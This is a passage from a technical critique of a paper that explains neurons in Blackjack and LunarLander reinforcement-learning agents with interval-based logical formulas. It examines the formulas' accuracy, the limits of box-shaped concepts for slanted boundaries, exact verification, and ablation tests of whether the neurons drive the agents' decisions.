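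Leg contact is useful for the agent to track because it affects the reward. In Oleg Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, the program that simulates the task, the agent gains 10 points for each leg that touches the ground and loses them if that leg lifts off again. Jiang and colleagues interpret the neuron as an indicator that the craft has landed. This interpretation is nearly right, but a craft that bounces or comes down far from the pad can also have both legs on the ground, and the agent gets the landing bonus only once the craft has stopped moving.

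They call neuron 9 a monitor of the low-altitude left region. Its formula scores 0.840:

(left leg touching OR $x$ below −0.02) AND NOT in the top height interval

Whether this means low altitude depends on where the top interval starts, which is 0.91 in the paper's text but 1.37 in its table of thresholds. In *lunar_lander.py*, the craft starts 9.4 length units above zero height, which the program divides by 6.67 to get $y = 1.41$. In free fall, the craft falls below 1.37 after about 12 steps, or a quarter of a second. The random push at the start can reduce this to a few steps or extend it to about forty.

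If the boundary is 1.37, neuron 9 covers the left side at almost any height. A boundary of 0.91 would fit the description better, but the formula would still exclude only the top third of the descent. Unless the table is wrong, 1.37 is more likely, because the paper numbers its intervals from the bottom up and the fourth should lie above the third cut, which is 1.37.

The paper's label "far left" for $x$ below −0.02 is also misleading, since the pad runs from −0.2 to 0.2. The paper says the leg term extends the neuron to ground contact "in this region", but the formula doesn't restrict that term to the left, so a craft resting on the right end of the pad satisfies it.

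The names of the legs may be swapped. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* lists two contact entries without specifying which leg comes first, and in *lunar_lander.py* the first entry belongs to the leg on the right of the craft. If Jiang and colleagues took the first entry to be the left leg, neuron 9 responds to contact by the right leg. Neuron 19 would be unaffected because it requires contact by both legs.

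### Neuron 41 and the "high-energy" state

Neuron 41 has the highest score, 0.999, and the most complicated of the LunarLander formulas:

((rotation rate at most 0 OR $v_x$ from −0.34 to 0.48) AND NOT right leg touching) OR $v_x$ above 0.48 OR in the top height interval

Jiang and colleagues focus on the last two terms and interpret the neuron as monitoring a "high-energy" state, in which the craft is high or moving sideways fast.

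The formula becomes easier to read if one considers the right leg first. When that leg is off the ground, the two speed terms combine into "$v_x$ above −0.34", and the formula reduces to

$v_x$ above −0.34 OR rotation rate at most 0 OR in the top height interval

This is false only when the craft is simultaneously moving left at 0.34 or more, rotating anticlockwise and below the top height interval. When the right leg touches the ground, the craft can't be in the top interval, so the formula is true only if the craft slides to the right at more than 0.48, which should be very rare. So in almost all cases, neuron 41 is active when the right leg is off the ground, except during one kind of leftward movement.

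The interval from −0.34 to 0.48 is wide and includes zero, which means no sideways movement. Using the conversion factor of 5 in Gymnasium's documentation, it covers speeds of up to 1.7 length units per second leftward and 2.4 rightward, on a screen 20 units wide. The lander's sideways velocity probably stays within this interval for most of a normal landing.

The table applies the three formulas to four invented states.

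| State | Neuron 19 | Neuron 9 | Neuron 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering motionless just above the centre of the pad | false | false | true |
| Motionless in the air at $x = -0.4$, $y = 1.1$ | false | true if the top interval starts at 1.37, false if at 0.91 | true |
| At rest on the right end of the pad, both legs down | true | true | false |
| At $x = 0.3$, $y = 0.5$, moving left at 0.6 and rotating anticlockwise | false | false | false |

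The first and last rows contradict the "high-energy" reading. The formula is true for a motionless craft just above the pad, which has almost no energy, and false for a craft that is moving left at 0.6 and rotating, which has far more. The formula also omits vertical speed, which accounts for much of the energy in a fall.

The height discrepancy matters less here than for neuron 9. It affects only states with $y$ between 0.91 and 1.37 in which the craft is also moving left at 0.34 or more and rotating anticlockwise. It still weakens the description, because with a boundary at 1.37 the height term picks out the start of the episode rather than high altitude in general.

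Neuron 41 may instead support the left engine throughout the flight, except when firing it would be a bad idea. This reading fits the formula better. Jiang and colleagues list the neuron among the three that contribute most to firing the left engine, which in *lunar_lander.py* pushes the craft to the left and turns it anticlockwise. The neuron is off when the craft is already moving left quickly and turning anticlockwise, when firing that engine would add to both motions. It is also off in most states where the right leg is on the ground. The paper gives no output weights for the LunarLander neurons, so readers can't check how much more neuron 41 contributes to the left engine than to the others.

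Neurons 19 and 41 also overlap more than their descriptions suggest. Neuron 19 is on when both legs are down, and neuron 41 is mostly on when the right leg is up. Together they largely track whether the craft has touched down, though both can be off when only the right leg touches.

Neuron 41's near-perfect score may be less surprising than it looks, because most states in a landing are airborne and the one-term formula "NOT right leg touching" might already score well. Jiang and colleagues don't report that formula's score, so it is unclear how much the other four terms add.

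### What is still missing

Each agent has 64 neurons in its penultimate layer, so the eight formulas cover about 6% of the 128 neurons. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many of the others passed the 5% activity cutoff, how many had a well-matching formula, or how they chose their examples. They plot the mean score for networks of different sizes, but a mean of 0.6 could come from a layer where every neuron scores 0.6 or from one where half score 0.95 and half score 0.25. The formulas would describe every neuron roughly in the first layer, but would describe half the neurons well and the rest poorly in the second.

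The paper also explains only one trained agent per environment. Training normally starts from random weights, so neuron 28 in a second Blackjack agent would probably do something unrelated, and one would have to search the layer for a neuron with a similar formula. If nine out of ten agents had a neuron for totals of 17 to 21, that would suggest that the task itself encourages networks to form one, whereas if only one did, neuron 28 would be an accident of a single training run. The paper calls the agents near-optimal but gives no average rewards in its text, which makes it harder to tell whether a strange formula reflects a strange neuron or a mistake in the agent's play.

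The February version also covers a LunarLander agent with continuous engine settings, trained with PPO. It claims that changing the state to violate a neuron's formula reliably deactivated the neuron in this agent too, but gives no numbers. The revision drops this agent and uses DQN for both environments, so there are no published scores for PPO agents, where value-sensitive intervals are most likely to cause problems.

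Nobody appears to have replicated these results or applied the method to another agent. Doing so should take little effort or computing power, since the code is public, the networks are tiny and both environments run on an ordinary computer. Rerunning the code could also show which height threshold the program used and where the brackets belong in the formula for neuron 60.

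## Does the formula describe what the neuron computes?

A formula built from intervals divides the states into boxes, but the boundary where a neuron switches on is usually slanted. The formula can therefore match the neuron on the states an agent visits and still misdescribe what the neuron computes. The two versions of the paper by Jiang and colleagues illustrate this problem by giving different formulas for what seems to be the same neuron. In networks this small, a solver could check a formula on every state in a region, not just on a sample.

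### Slanted boundaries

A first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. Suppose a LunarLander neuron has the activation $h = 4x + 2v_x - 1$. At $x = 0.25$, it is on whenever the craft is moving right. At $x = 0.5$, it is on unless the craft is moving left at 0.5 or faster. This is useful to compute because position plus a multiple of velocity indicates where the craft is heading. But the boundary is a sloping line in the plane of $x$ and $v_x$, so no interval of either variable alone describes it. An interval could describe the boundary only if the neuron had a single nonzero weight, which ordinary training doesn't produce.

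In later layers, the boundary of the region where a neuron is active bends. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) uses a small network with two inputs as its running example. The network's first layer outputs $a = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $b = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, and one neuron in the second layer has the activation $0.5a - 0.2b$. Where $a$ and $b$ are both positive, this equals $0.3x_1 - 0.7x_2$, so the neuron is active below a line with slope 3/7. Where $b$ is zero, the activation is $0.5a$, so the neuron is active below a line with slope 1. The lines meet at the origin, where the boundary has its one bend.

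Gopinath and colleagues prove the general rule for ReLU networks. For any fixed pattern of earlier neurons being on or off, a later neuron is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the inputs that produce the pattern satisfy a set of linear inequalities. In the February version, the LunarLander neurons that Jiang and colleagues explain are in the second hidden layer, so each takes its input from 64 neurons. The flat boundaries of those 64 neurons can divide the space of the six continuous variables into about 83 million regions for each of the four combinations of leg contacts, and the explained neuron's boundary can have a different slope in every region it crosses. A trained network probably has far fewer regions in the part of the state space that the agent visits, but five interval concepts can't match even a few dozen slopes.

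Leg contacts don't have this problem because they are either 0 or 1. A neuron with the activation $L + R - 1.5$ is active exactly when both legs touch the ground, and one with $L + R - 0.5$ is active exactly when at least one does. Blackjack doesn't have the problem either, since every possible sum and card has its own concept.

### How well boxes can fit a diagonal

Suppose a neuron is active when $x + y$ exceeds 1, where $x$ and $y$ both run from 0 to 1 and the states are spread evenly over the square. Dividing each variable's range into $K$ equal intervals gives $K^2$ cells. Two states in the same cell satisfy the same concepts, so a formula of any length is true for every state in a cell or for none of them.

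| Cells | Number of cells | Part of each cell where the neuron is active |
|---|---|---|
| Above the diagonal | $K(K-1)/2$ | all |
| Crossed by the diagonal | $K$ | half |
| Below the diagonal | $K(K-1)/2$ | none |

The best formula is true in every cell above the diagonal and in none below it. Suppose it is also true in $m$ of the crossed cells. Measured in cells, the neuron and the formula are both on in an area of $K(K-1)/2 + m/2$. At least one is on in $K^2/2 + m/2$, which is the neuron's half of the square plus the inactive halves of the $m$ cells. The Jaccard score is therefore

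$$J = \frac{K(K-1) + m}{K^2 + m}$$

Adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 makes it larger, so the formula should include all $K$ crossed cells:

$$J_{\max} = \frac{K^2}{K^2 + K} = \frac{K}{K+1}$$

The revision uses four intervals per variable, so no formula can score above 0.80. A score of 0.90 would take nine intervals, and 0.95 would take nineteen.

The limit of five concepts lowers the score only slightly here. The formula "($x$ in the third interval AND NOT $y$ in the lowest) OR $x$ in the highest OR $y$ in the highest" has four concepts and scores 15/19, or 0.79. Reaching 0.80 takes six concepts, because the formula must distinguish all four intervals of each variable, which takes three concepts per variable. The limit matters more with a third variable. For a neuron that is active when $x + y + z$ exceeds 1.5, the highest possible score rises to 0.88, because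 64 cells follow the boundary more closely than 16, but a formula needs at least nine concepts to reach it.

Real states aren't spread evenly, so the ceiling for an actual neuron may be higher if few states lie near the boundary, or lower if the agent spends much of its time there. The latter can easily happen in a control task. For example, an agent that starts correcting its drift at a certain combination of position and speed will tend to keep the craft close to that combination.

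Neurons 19 and 41, whose formulas rely heavily on leg contacts, score well above 0.80. Neuron 9, whose formula relies more on position and height, scores only slightly above 0.80. One would expect this difference if slanted boundaries were the main source of error, but three neurons are too few to show that they are.

The neuron in this example computes one of the simplest functions a neuron can, but its best formula looks like a complicated mixture of conditions. A low score can therefore mean that the concepts don't match the form of the neuron's function. Allowing concepts such as "$x + y$ is above 1" would fix this example, and sums of two variables are still easy to read. A weighted sum of all eight variables would fit a first-layer neuron perfectly, but it would only repeat the neuron's equation.

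### Two versions, different formulas

The vocabulary changed between the two versions of the paper, and so did the formulas.

| Neuron | February 2025 | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | left leg OR right leg touching | left leg AND right leg touching |
| 41 | tilt between −0.15 and 0.15 AND NOT left leg touching | a combination of rotation rate, sideways speed, height and right-leg contact |
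| 5 | a combination of position, tilt and sideways speed | dominated by "$x$ above 0.23", with no full formula printed |

The neurons probably come from the same network. In both versions, neuron 5 has an activation of 4.00 in one example state and −4.48 in another, and two separately trained networks would be unlikely to match to two decimal places. However, Jiang and colleagues don't say they reused the network, and they could have copied the example from one version to the other without recomputing it.

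The two formulas for neuron 19 differ only when exactly one leg touches the ground. A landing craft spends little time in that position, so few probing states distinguish the formulas. The later search must have tried both, since each combines two concepts. It would have selected OR if the neuron had been active in more than about half of the one-legged states, so the neuron was active in at most about half in that sample. Computing the activation in a few dozen one-legged states would show whether either formula is right.

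When the craft is motionless in the air with a tilt of 0.3, neuron 41 should be off according to the February formula and on according to the later one. Because the later formula scores 0.999, tilt can have little effect on the neuron unless strongly tilted craft were rare among the probing states. The change from the left leg in the February formula to the right leg in the later one may only reflect how the researchers named the two contact entries.

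Neuron 5 allows a closer comparison because its February formula is complete:

(NOT $x$ in [−0.25, 0] AND NOT $\theta$ in [−1, −0.15] AND ($v_x$ in [−0.4, 0.2] OR $x$ in [0.25, 0.4])) OR $\theta$ in [0.15, 1]

The example state has $x = 0.27$, $v_x = -0.13$ and $\theta = 0.13$. To test whether the neuron affects the agent's action, Jiang and colleagues moved the craft to $x = -0.24$ and left the rest of the state unchanged. These two states also give some evidence about the formulas. The table adds two positions that they did not report.

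| Position $x$ | February formula | "$x$ above 0.23" | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | true | true | 4.00 |
| 0.10 | true | false | unpublished |
| −0.24 | false | false | −4.48 |
| −0.26 | true | false | unpublished |

Both descriptions are true in the first published state and false in the second, so these states can't show which is right. The descriptions differ at $x = 0.10$, and running the network once on that state would show which is right there. A negative activation would refute the February formula at that point. A positive activation would show that the neuron can be active when $x$ is below 0.23, but it would not refute the later formula, which may contain other terms that are true at 0.10.

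The two known activations give some evidence for the February formula. If the activation changed at a constant rate between them, it would cross zero at about $x = 0.03$ and be about 1.2 at $x = 0.10$. The rate may vary because other neurons switch on or off along the way. But for the boundary to lie at 0.23 on this line, the activation would have to rise by 4 within a distance of 0.04, about six times the average rate.

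The February formula also has a problem, on the last line of the table. It excludes only positions from −0.25 to 0, so the neuron should be active again at −0.26. Its activation would then have to rise from −4.48 to above zero within a distance of 0.02, which is very unlikely. More plausibly, the formula doesn't exclude positions further left because few probing states had the craft there, so excluding them would have used up another concept and hardly changed the score.

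Both versions may therefore roughly approximate the same slanted boundary with different sets of boxes. One could check by varying $x$ in small steps at each of several sideways speeds and noting where the activation crosses zero. If the crossing point shifts with the speed, the boundary is slanted and neither vocabulary can describe it exactly.

### Why several formulas can fit equally well

An agent's behaviour determines which states it visits, so the variables in those states are strongly related. For example, a trained lander descends slowly when it is near the ground, so "low" and "low AND descending slowly" are true in almost exactly the same states during its landings. Suppose that a neuron is active in 4,000 of 10,000 probing states and that "low AND descending slowly" matches it perfectly. If "low" is true in those 4,000 states and 20 others, it scores 4,000/4,020, or 0.995. A reader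 would treat the two formulas as equivalent, but they differ in the 20 states where the craft is about to hit the ground too fast.

Many more formulas fit if longer ones are allowed. The revised vocabulary gives at most 16,384 combinations of intervals and leg contacts. If the probing states fall into 1,000 of these, every way of marking the other 15,384 as on or off fits the data equally well. The search returns a short formula, which is easier to read. But its shortness depends on the chosen vocabulary and is no evidence that the network treats the unseen combinations as the formula does. La Rosa and Gilpin call the untested parts of such formulas "unverified".

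New landings by the same agent test the formula only in common situations. If 10,000 states come from about 40 landings and a formula makes no mistake in any of them, it could still fail in as many as 7% of landings, at the usual 95% confidence level. States from a weaker agent, random actions or unusual starting positions would reveal more disagreements between the formula and the neuron. Some of these would be unimportant, since a network's activations can be arbitrary in states unlike any it trained on. The useful test states are those the agent can reach but rarely does.

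Rules for image networks also become less reliable when they are based on few examples. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that learns rules of the form "if these neurons have these values, the network gives this answer". It shows three rules for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, each of which was right for every training image it covered. On new images, the rule that covered 4,332 training images was still right every time, the one that covered 917 was right 95% of the time, and the one that covered 54 was right 80% of the time. These rules connect neurons to answers, not inputs to neurons, but they would overfit for the same reason.

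### Checking a formula on every state in a box

A sample can reveal that a formula is wrong, but it can't prove that the formula is right. For a single first-layer neuron, the proof takes one line of arithmetic. Take $h = 4x + 2v_x - 1$ again and the claim that the neuron is active whenever $x$ is between 0.3 and 0.6 and $v_x$ is between −0.2 and 0.4. Both weights are positive, so the activation is lowest when both variables are at their lowest:

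$$h_{\min} = 4(0.3) + 2(-0.2) - 1 = -0.2$$

The corner (0.3, −0.2) is a counterexample to the claim. If the box is cut at $v_x = 0$, the minimum in the upper half is $4(0.3) + 2(0) - 1 = 0.2$, so the neuron is active throughout that half and no sampling is needed to confirm it.

In the second layer, the same method can give bounds that are too loose. The neuron with the bent boundary has the activation $0.5a - 0.2b$. In the box with $x_1$ from 1 to 2 and $x_2$ from 0 to 0.4, $a$ is at least 0.6 and $b$ is at most 2.4, so the activation is at least $0.3 - 0.48 = -0.18$. This bound is negative, so it doesn't show whether the neuron is active throughout the box. But $a$ is lowest at $x_1 = 1$ and $b$ is highest at $x_1 = 2$, so the two extremes can't occur together. Since $a$ and $b are positive throughout the box, the activation there equals $0.3x_1 - 0.7x_2$. Its minimum is $0.3 - 0.28 = 0.02$,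 so the neuron is active everywhere in the box.

Modern verification tools do the same on a larger scale. They express the bounds in terms of the inputs, and if the result is still inconclusive, they split the box or handle the cases where an earlier neuron is on or off separately. Solvers such as Marabou, which Prophecy uses, search the box for an input that violates the claim and either return one or prove that none exists. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the size of the network (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*). Good splitting rules help a lot in practice. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025), adaptive splitting made checks of a small recurrent LunarLander policy about ten times faster over longer sequences of steps.

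The neurons that Jiang and colleagues explain should be easy to check by these standards. A researcher can discard everything above a neuron and treat its activation as the network's output. For a second-layer LunarLander neuron, this leaves a network with 641 weights and constants. The networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, have about 13,000. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly competition that includes them among its standard tests. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues proved 3,600 properties of one ACAS Xu network, taking an average of a minute each. Each property fixed which neurons were on in the earlier layers, which makes a proof much easier. A property covering a wide range of inputs was still undecided after 12 hours. Short formulas also cover wide ranges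 of inputs, so some checks could take longer than the size of the network suggests.

A short rule that fits the data often fails an exact check. At the fifth layer of the ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues found a pattern that covered 109,417 inputs, and the network's answer for all of them was "clear of conflict". To prove the rule, they had to add conditions until the pattern fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Similarly, if Prophecy can't prove a rule for a whole region, it shrinks the region, if necessary to a single input. The proved rule may therefore cover much less than the original, so a published proof should include the region it covers.

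One can also start from the neuron instead of a formula and compute the states in which it is active. Marzari and colleagues compare tools that find all the inputs leading to a given output. For a LunarLander policy, one tool found regions covering 75% of these inputs in 85 seconds and included no wrong ones. Another covered 77% in 12 seconds, with an error of 0.5%. Applied to a hidden neuron, such a tool would give its active region directly, but as a list of regions too long to read as an explanation. Gopinath and colleagues make such regions readable by looking for a large box that lies entirely inside one. The neuron is active everywhere in the box, but the box may leave out much of the region. For the neuron that is active when $x + y$ exceeds 1, the largest such box covers only half of the active area.

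For neuron 19, four checks would be enough, one for each combination of leg contacts, with the other six variables free to vary within the limits seen in landings. If the neuron is active throughout the box with both legs down and inactive throughout the other three, the AND formula is exactly right within those limits. The same calculation also gives the neuron's lowest and highest activation in each box, which shows how strongly it responds.

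The limits matter because boxes contain states that can't occur. A solver might refute a formula with a state in which the craft is high in the air but has one leg on the ground. Researchers would have to exclude such states or check whether the simulator can reach them. They would also have to choose outer limits for open-ended concepts such as "$x$ above 0.23". Few interval formulas will match the neuron in every possible state, so it may be more useful to ask how likely the two are to disagree. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) applies probabilistic checks to a network that lands a simulated rocket. The network has nine inputs and five layers of 20 neurons, and the conditions are ranges of state variables, such as a tilt between 6 and 20 degrees. Interval formulas have the same form, so the approach should carry over to hidden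 neurons.

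## Does the explained neuron drive the agent's decisions?

Jiang and colleagues tested four neurons by changing the state the agent was in. Each time, the neuron switched off and the agent chose a different action. But changing the state can affect all 64 neurons in the layer, so these tests don't show that the neuron caused the new choice. Testing this requires changing the neuron while keeping the state fixed. Researchers have done this with other agents, but apparently not with neurons explained by formulas. Rough calculations suggest that neuron 13 can determine whether the Blackjack agent hits, while neuron 28 probably doesn't affect the agent's choice to stick on 20.

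### Four changed states

Jiang and colleagues used the output weights to pick neurons strongly connected to particular actions. They then changed one state variable to make a neuron's formula false, and recorded the neuron's activation and the agent's action. The player had no usable ace in any of the Blackjack tests.

| Neuron | Change of state | Activation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (sum is 17 to 21) | sum from 20 to 14, dealer shows 9 | 2.044 → −1.030 | stick → hit |
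| 13 (sum is 6 to 10) | sum from 6 to 17, dealer shows 9 | 2.042 → −6.891 | hit → stick |
| 17 (dealer shows 7 to 10) | dealer's card from 9 to 5, sum is 15 | 1.069 → −0.921 | hit → stick |
| 5 (LunarLander) | $x$ from 0.27 to −0.24 | 4.00 → −4.48 | left engine → main engine |

The February version concludes that "the identified concepts genuinely capture the network's decision-making logic". The revision calls the relationship causal rather than correlational.

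The activations support the formulas but add little evidence beyond the scores. Neuron 28's score of 0.92 already implies that the neuron is active in at least 92% of the probing states where its formula is true and rarely active elsewhere, so one pair of states chosen to fit the formula was very likely to give the expected result.

The actions are even weaker evidence, because all three changes in Blackjack are what basic strategy prescribes. A competent player sticks on 20 but hits on 14 against a 9, hits on 6 but sticks on 17, and hits on 15 against a 9 but sticks on 15 against a 5. Any well-trained agent would make these switches, whichever neurons it used, so even a copy of neuron 28 with output weights of zero would pass the Blackjack test. A competent agent would also stop firing the lander's left engine when $x$ changes from $0.27$ to $-0.24$, because the engine pushes the craft towards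 the pad at the first position but would push it further away at the second.

Changing the sum from 6 to 17 in the test of neuron 13 makes that neuron's formula false, but it also makes the formula for neuron 28 true. If both neurons follow their formulas, neuron 13 stops favouring hitting just as neuron 28 starts favouring sticking. The test therefore can't show which of them changed the action, or whether other neurons did.

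Jiang and colleagues also claim that their method allows systematic control of the agent's behaviour. In these tests, however, they changed the behaviour by giving the agent a different hand, which would change how any competent player plays.

### Inputs that should cause a mistake

Changing the input is more informative when the neuron favours a wrong answer. Mu and Andreas designed such tests for their image and language networks. They picked neurons with large weights to a particular answer, read their formulas, and edited inputs by hand so that these neurons should push the network towards a wrong answer. They call the results "copy-paste" examples. The table shows four from the network that predicts whether a second sentence follows from a first.

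| Neuron is active when the second sentence contains | Edit | Correct answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" (unit 39) | "The ladies are cooking" becomes "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" | follows → neither | follows → contradicts |
| words like "couch" or "indoors" (unit 133) | adds "near a couch" to the second sentence | follows → neither | follows → contradicts |
| words like "sitting" or "eating" (unit 15) | removes from the first sentence that a woman is reaching into a golf hole | contradicts → neither | contradicts, unchanged |
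| words like "inside" or "indoors" (unit 941) | changes "station" to "pool" in the first sentence | follows → neither | follows, unchanged |

Unit 39 has a weight of 0.047 to "contradicts" and −0.117 to "follows", so it pushes the network towards the mistake it made. This is better evidence than the Blackjack tests because a sensible reader wouldn't make that mistake. The examples for units 15 and 941 are less direct. Their edits don't change the second sentence, so the neuron should stay active, and the network keeps its answer even though the correct answer has changed.

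In the image network, a neuron that responds to water that isn't blue contributes to the answer "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue, the answer changed to "grotto". Another neuron responds to ice and igloos and contributes to "clean room". Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room", and this worked reliably at different sizes and positions unless the igloo was very small. Pasting a cradle into a picture of a street to produce "fire escape" was less reliable.

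Mu and Andreas also tried the edited images on three other networks trained on the same scenes. Blue water misled several of them, but the igloo didn't. They take the blue-water result as a sign that the networks learned the same bias from their training data. That is probably right, but it weakens the case that the individual neuron caused the mistake, since other networks make the same mistake without it. The igloo mistake is more specific to the network they examined.

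Even these edits don't isolate the effect of a single neuron. Adding "nobody" to a sentence changes many activations, and any of them could have produced the wrong answer. Mu and Andreas also give selected examples but no success rate, so it is unclear how often an edit based on a formula has the intended effect.

A similar test would be easy in Blackjack. The formula for neuron 28 includes a sum of 17 with a usable ace, where the neuron should favour sticking. But that hand can't go bust on the next card, and the player should hit. Against a dealer's 9, hitting loses 0.15 on average and sticking loses 0.42. If the agent sticks, neuron 28 may be causing the mistake. If it hits, something else in the network outweighs the neuron.

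### How much each neuron adds

For a neuron in the penultimate layer, the direct effect on the choice follows from its activation and weights. Neuron $i$ adds the following amount to the margin for sticking, which is the score of sticking minus the score of hitting:

$$\Delta_i(s) = (v_{\text{stick},i} - v_{\text{hit},i})\,\max(0, h_i(s))$$

In its original state, neuron 28 adds 0.214 × 2.044, or 0.44, to the margin for sticking. Neuron 13 adds 0.94 to the margin for hitting, and neuron 17 adds 0.12. In the changed states, all three activations are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero and the neurons add nothing. Neuron 13's drop to −0.001 would therefore have had the same effect on the scores as its actual drop to −6.891.

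Whether 0.44 is large depends on the total margin, which Jiang and colleagues don't report. The rules of the game give a rough substitute, because a well-trained Q-network should estimate rewards close to the true averages. With an endless deck and a dealer who draws to 17, sticking on 20 against a 9 earns 0.76 on average and hitting loses 0.85, so the margin for sticking is 1.61. The table gives margins calculated the same way for the other two neurons, assuming optimal play after the first decision.

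| Neuron | Original state | Neuron adds | Margin under optimal play | Margin without the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 20 against a 9 | 0.44 for sticking | 1.61 for sticking | 1.17 for sticking |
| 13 | 6 against a 9 | 0.94 for hitting | 0.25 for hitting | 0.69 for sticking |
| 17 | 15 against a 9 | 0.12 for hitting | 0.07 for hitting | 0.05 for sticking |

If the agent's estimates are close to these values, it would still stick on 20 without neuron 28, but without neuron 13 it would stick on 6, a terrible play. The result for neuron 17 is uncertain because an error of 0.05 in the agent's estimates would be enough to reverse it.

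The agent's estimates could be fairly inaccurate, especially for hitting on 20, which a trained agent rarely tries. But neuron 28 would be decisive in that hand only if the agent's margin were below 0.44, and the margin under optimal play is 1.61. The neuron also accounts for only part of the change in the published test. Between a sum of 20 and a sum of 14, the margin under optimal play moves by 1.72, from 1.61 in favor of sticking to 0.11 in favor of hitting. Neuron 28 contributes 0.44 of that, or about a quarter.

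The same calculation isn't possible for neuron 5 without its output weights. It would also need three margins instead of one, since the agent chooses between firing the left engine and three other actions.

### Changing the neuron instead of the state

Ablating a penultimate neuron in a single state takes one subtraction, as in the last column of the table. Jiang and colleagues could have shown whether the neuron drives the agent's decision in their four examples by printing the scores of all actions. To measure a neuron's effect on play overall, one would fix its output at every step, let the agent play complete episodes, and compare the average return with the unmodified agent's. In Blackjack, one could also check which of the 280 states lead the agent to choose differently.

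The result can depend on the value at which the neuron is fixed. Zero is a natural choice for a neuron that is usually inactive. But a neuron that is active in 90% of states adds a fairly steady amount to the scores, and the rest of the network has adapted to it during training. Fixing the neuron at its average output, called mean ablation, keeps this steady amount and removes only the variation. However, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which studies networks that score a language model's answers, reports that the effects of mean ablation varied much more from model to model than those of setting neurons to zero.

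The opposite experiment restores the neuron's old value in the changed state. For neuron 28, one would give the agent a sum of 14 but fix the neuron's activation at 2.044, its value when the sum was 20. If the agent goes back to sticking, the neuron can produce that decision by itself.

| Neuron | Changed state | Margin under optimal play | Margin with the old value restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 14 against a 9 | 0.11 for hitting | 0.33 for sticking |
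| 13 | 17 against a 9 | 0.13 for sticking | 0.81 for hitting |
| 17 | 15 against a 5 | 0.22 for sticking | 0.10 for sticking |

On these figures, restoring neuron 28 would make the agent stick on 14, but removing it wouldn't stop the agent from sticking on 20. The results differ because the decision is close on 14 against a 9 but not on 20. A neuron matters most where the other neurons leave the two scores nearly equal, so a test in one state is weak evidence of its importance in general.

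*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar swap in language models. It runs the model on the original input of a task but sets 0.1% of the neurons to the values they would have had on a different input. The drop in accuracy measures how much the task depends on those neurons.

None of this tests the formula itself. Ablation may show that neuron 28 matters, but the reason could be something the formula leaves out, such as how its activation differs between 17 and 21. To test the formula, one would replace the neuron with it. Whenever the formula is true, the replacement outputs the neuron's average active value, and otherwise it outputs zero. The useful comparison is with mean ablation:

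$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{R_{\text{formula}} - R_{\text{mean}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{mean}}}$$

Here $R$ is the average return per hand with the formula, the constant average or the original neuron in place. Suppose the original agent loses 0.05 per hand, the agent with the constant loses 0.15, and the agent with the formula loses 0.07. The formula then recovers 80% of what the neuron's variation contributes to the return. If the constant works as well as the original neuron, the denominator is zero and the test can't evaluate the formula.

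This comparison would be especially useful for neuron 6, whose formula is true in nearly nine out of ten states. A replacement based on that formula would be almost constant, so it would have to do better than a fixed value to show that the excluded sums matter. Differences of 0.02 per hand take tens of thousands of hands to measure, because a single hand usually ends in a full win or loss. But with only 280 states, one can compute the expected return exactly.

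Mu and Andreas left open how well formulas could replace neurons, and whether a whole network could be reduced to a simple classifier that uses only the concepts in its neurons' formulas. Decision trees passed a test of this kind in OthelloGPT, but Jiang and colleagues didn't replace any neurons.

Ablations need a comparison group. If removing almost any neuron makes the agent play worse, a drop in return after removing neuron 28 doesn't show that this neuron is especially important. The reward-model study found that its selected neurons had more influence than randomly chosen ones. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) compares zeroing the 20% of neurons most involved in predicting a reward with zeroing a random 20%. For an agent, the random neurons should be active about as often as the explained ones and have similar output weights. Otherwise the comparison may only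 show that neurons with large weights have large effects.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses a more precise control. It studies a network that solves number puzzles, in which some neurons respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. The researchers collected 1,000 boards with two such cells and mean-ablated the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill. The correct digit's score for that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the score for the other cell rose by only 0.66. General damage to the network would have affected both cells, so the neurons must have a specific role in filling their own cell. The network isn't a reinforcement learning agent, but the experiment combines a logical description of a neuron with a test of its effect, which the Blackjack and LunarLander neurons still lack.

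### Agents with neurons removed

Ablation of agents began with groups of neurons. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, studied a robot that learned to guide a metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. They divided the second-to-last layer of its network into ten groups and set each group to zero in turn. Removing a group shifted the robot's movement in one direction, whatever the camera image showed, but only a few groups had a large effect. The robot could still move in every direction after any single group was removed. They measured these changes in the network's output on a small set of images, so it is unclear whether the robot would still have completed the task.

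Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, directly measured how removing neurons affects performance. They trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, to swing the pole up and then balance it, and to swing up a pendulum without a cart. Each agent had hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons. The researchers removed blocks of 5% to 90% of a layer by setting them to zero. Removing half of the first layer generally made no difference in the balancing task. Removing 30% of the second layer almost always seriously hurt performance in both cart tasks, but in the pendulum task it often had little effect and sometimes even improved the return.

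Meyes and colleagues suggest that when removing a block of neurons does no harm, the block contains neurons that the agent doesn't use or that duplicate others, and that when removing a block improves performance, it contained neurons that interfered with the rest. Their experiments don't distinguish between unused and duplicated neurons. Removing two blocks separately and then together could help distinguish them. If removing either block alone is harmless but removing both is harmful, the blocks probably duplicate each other.

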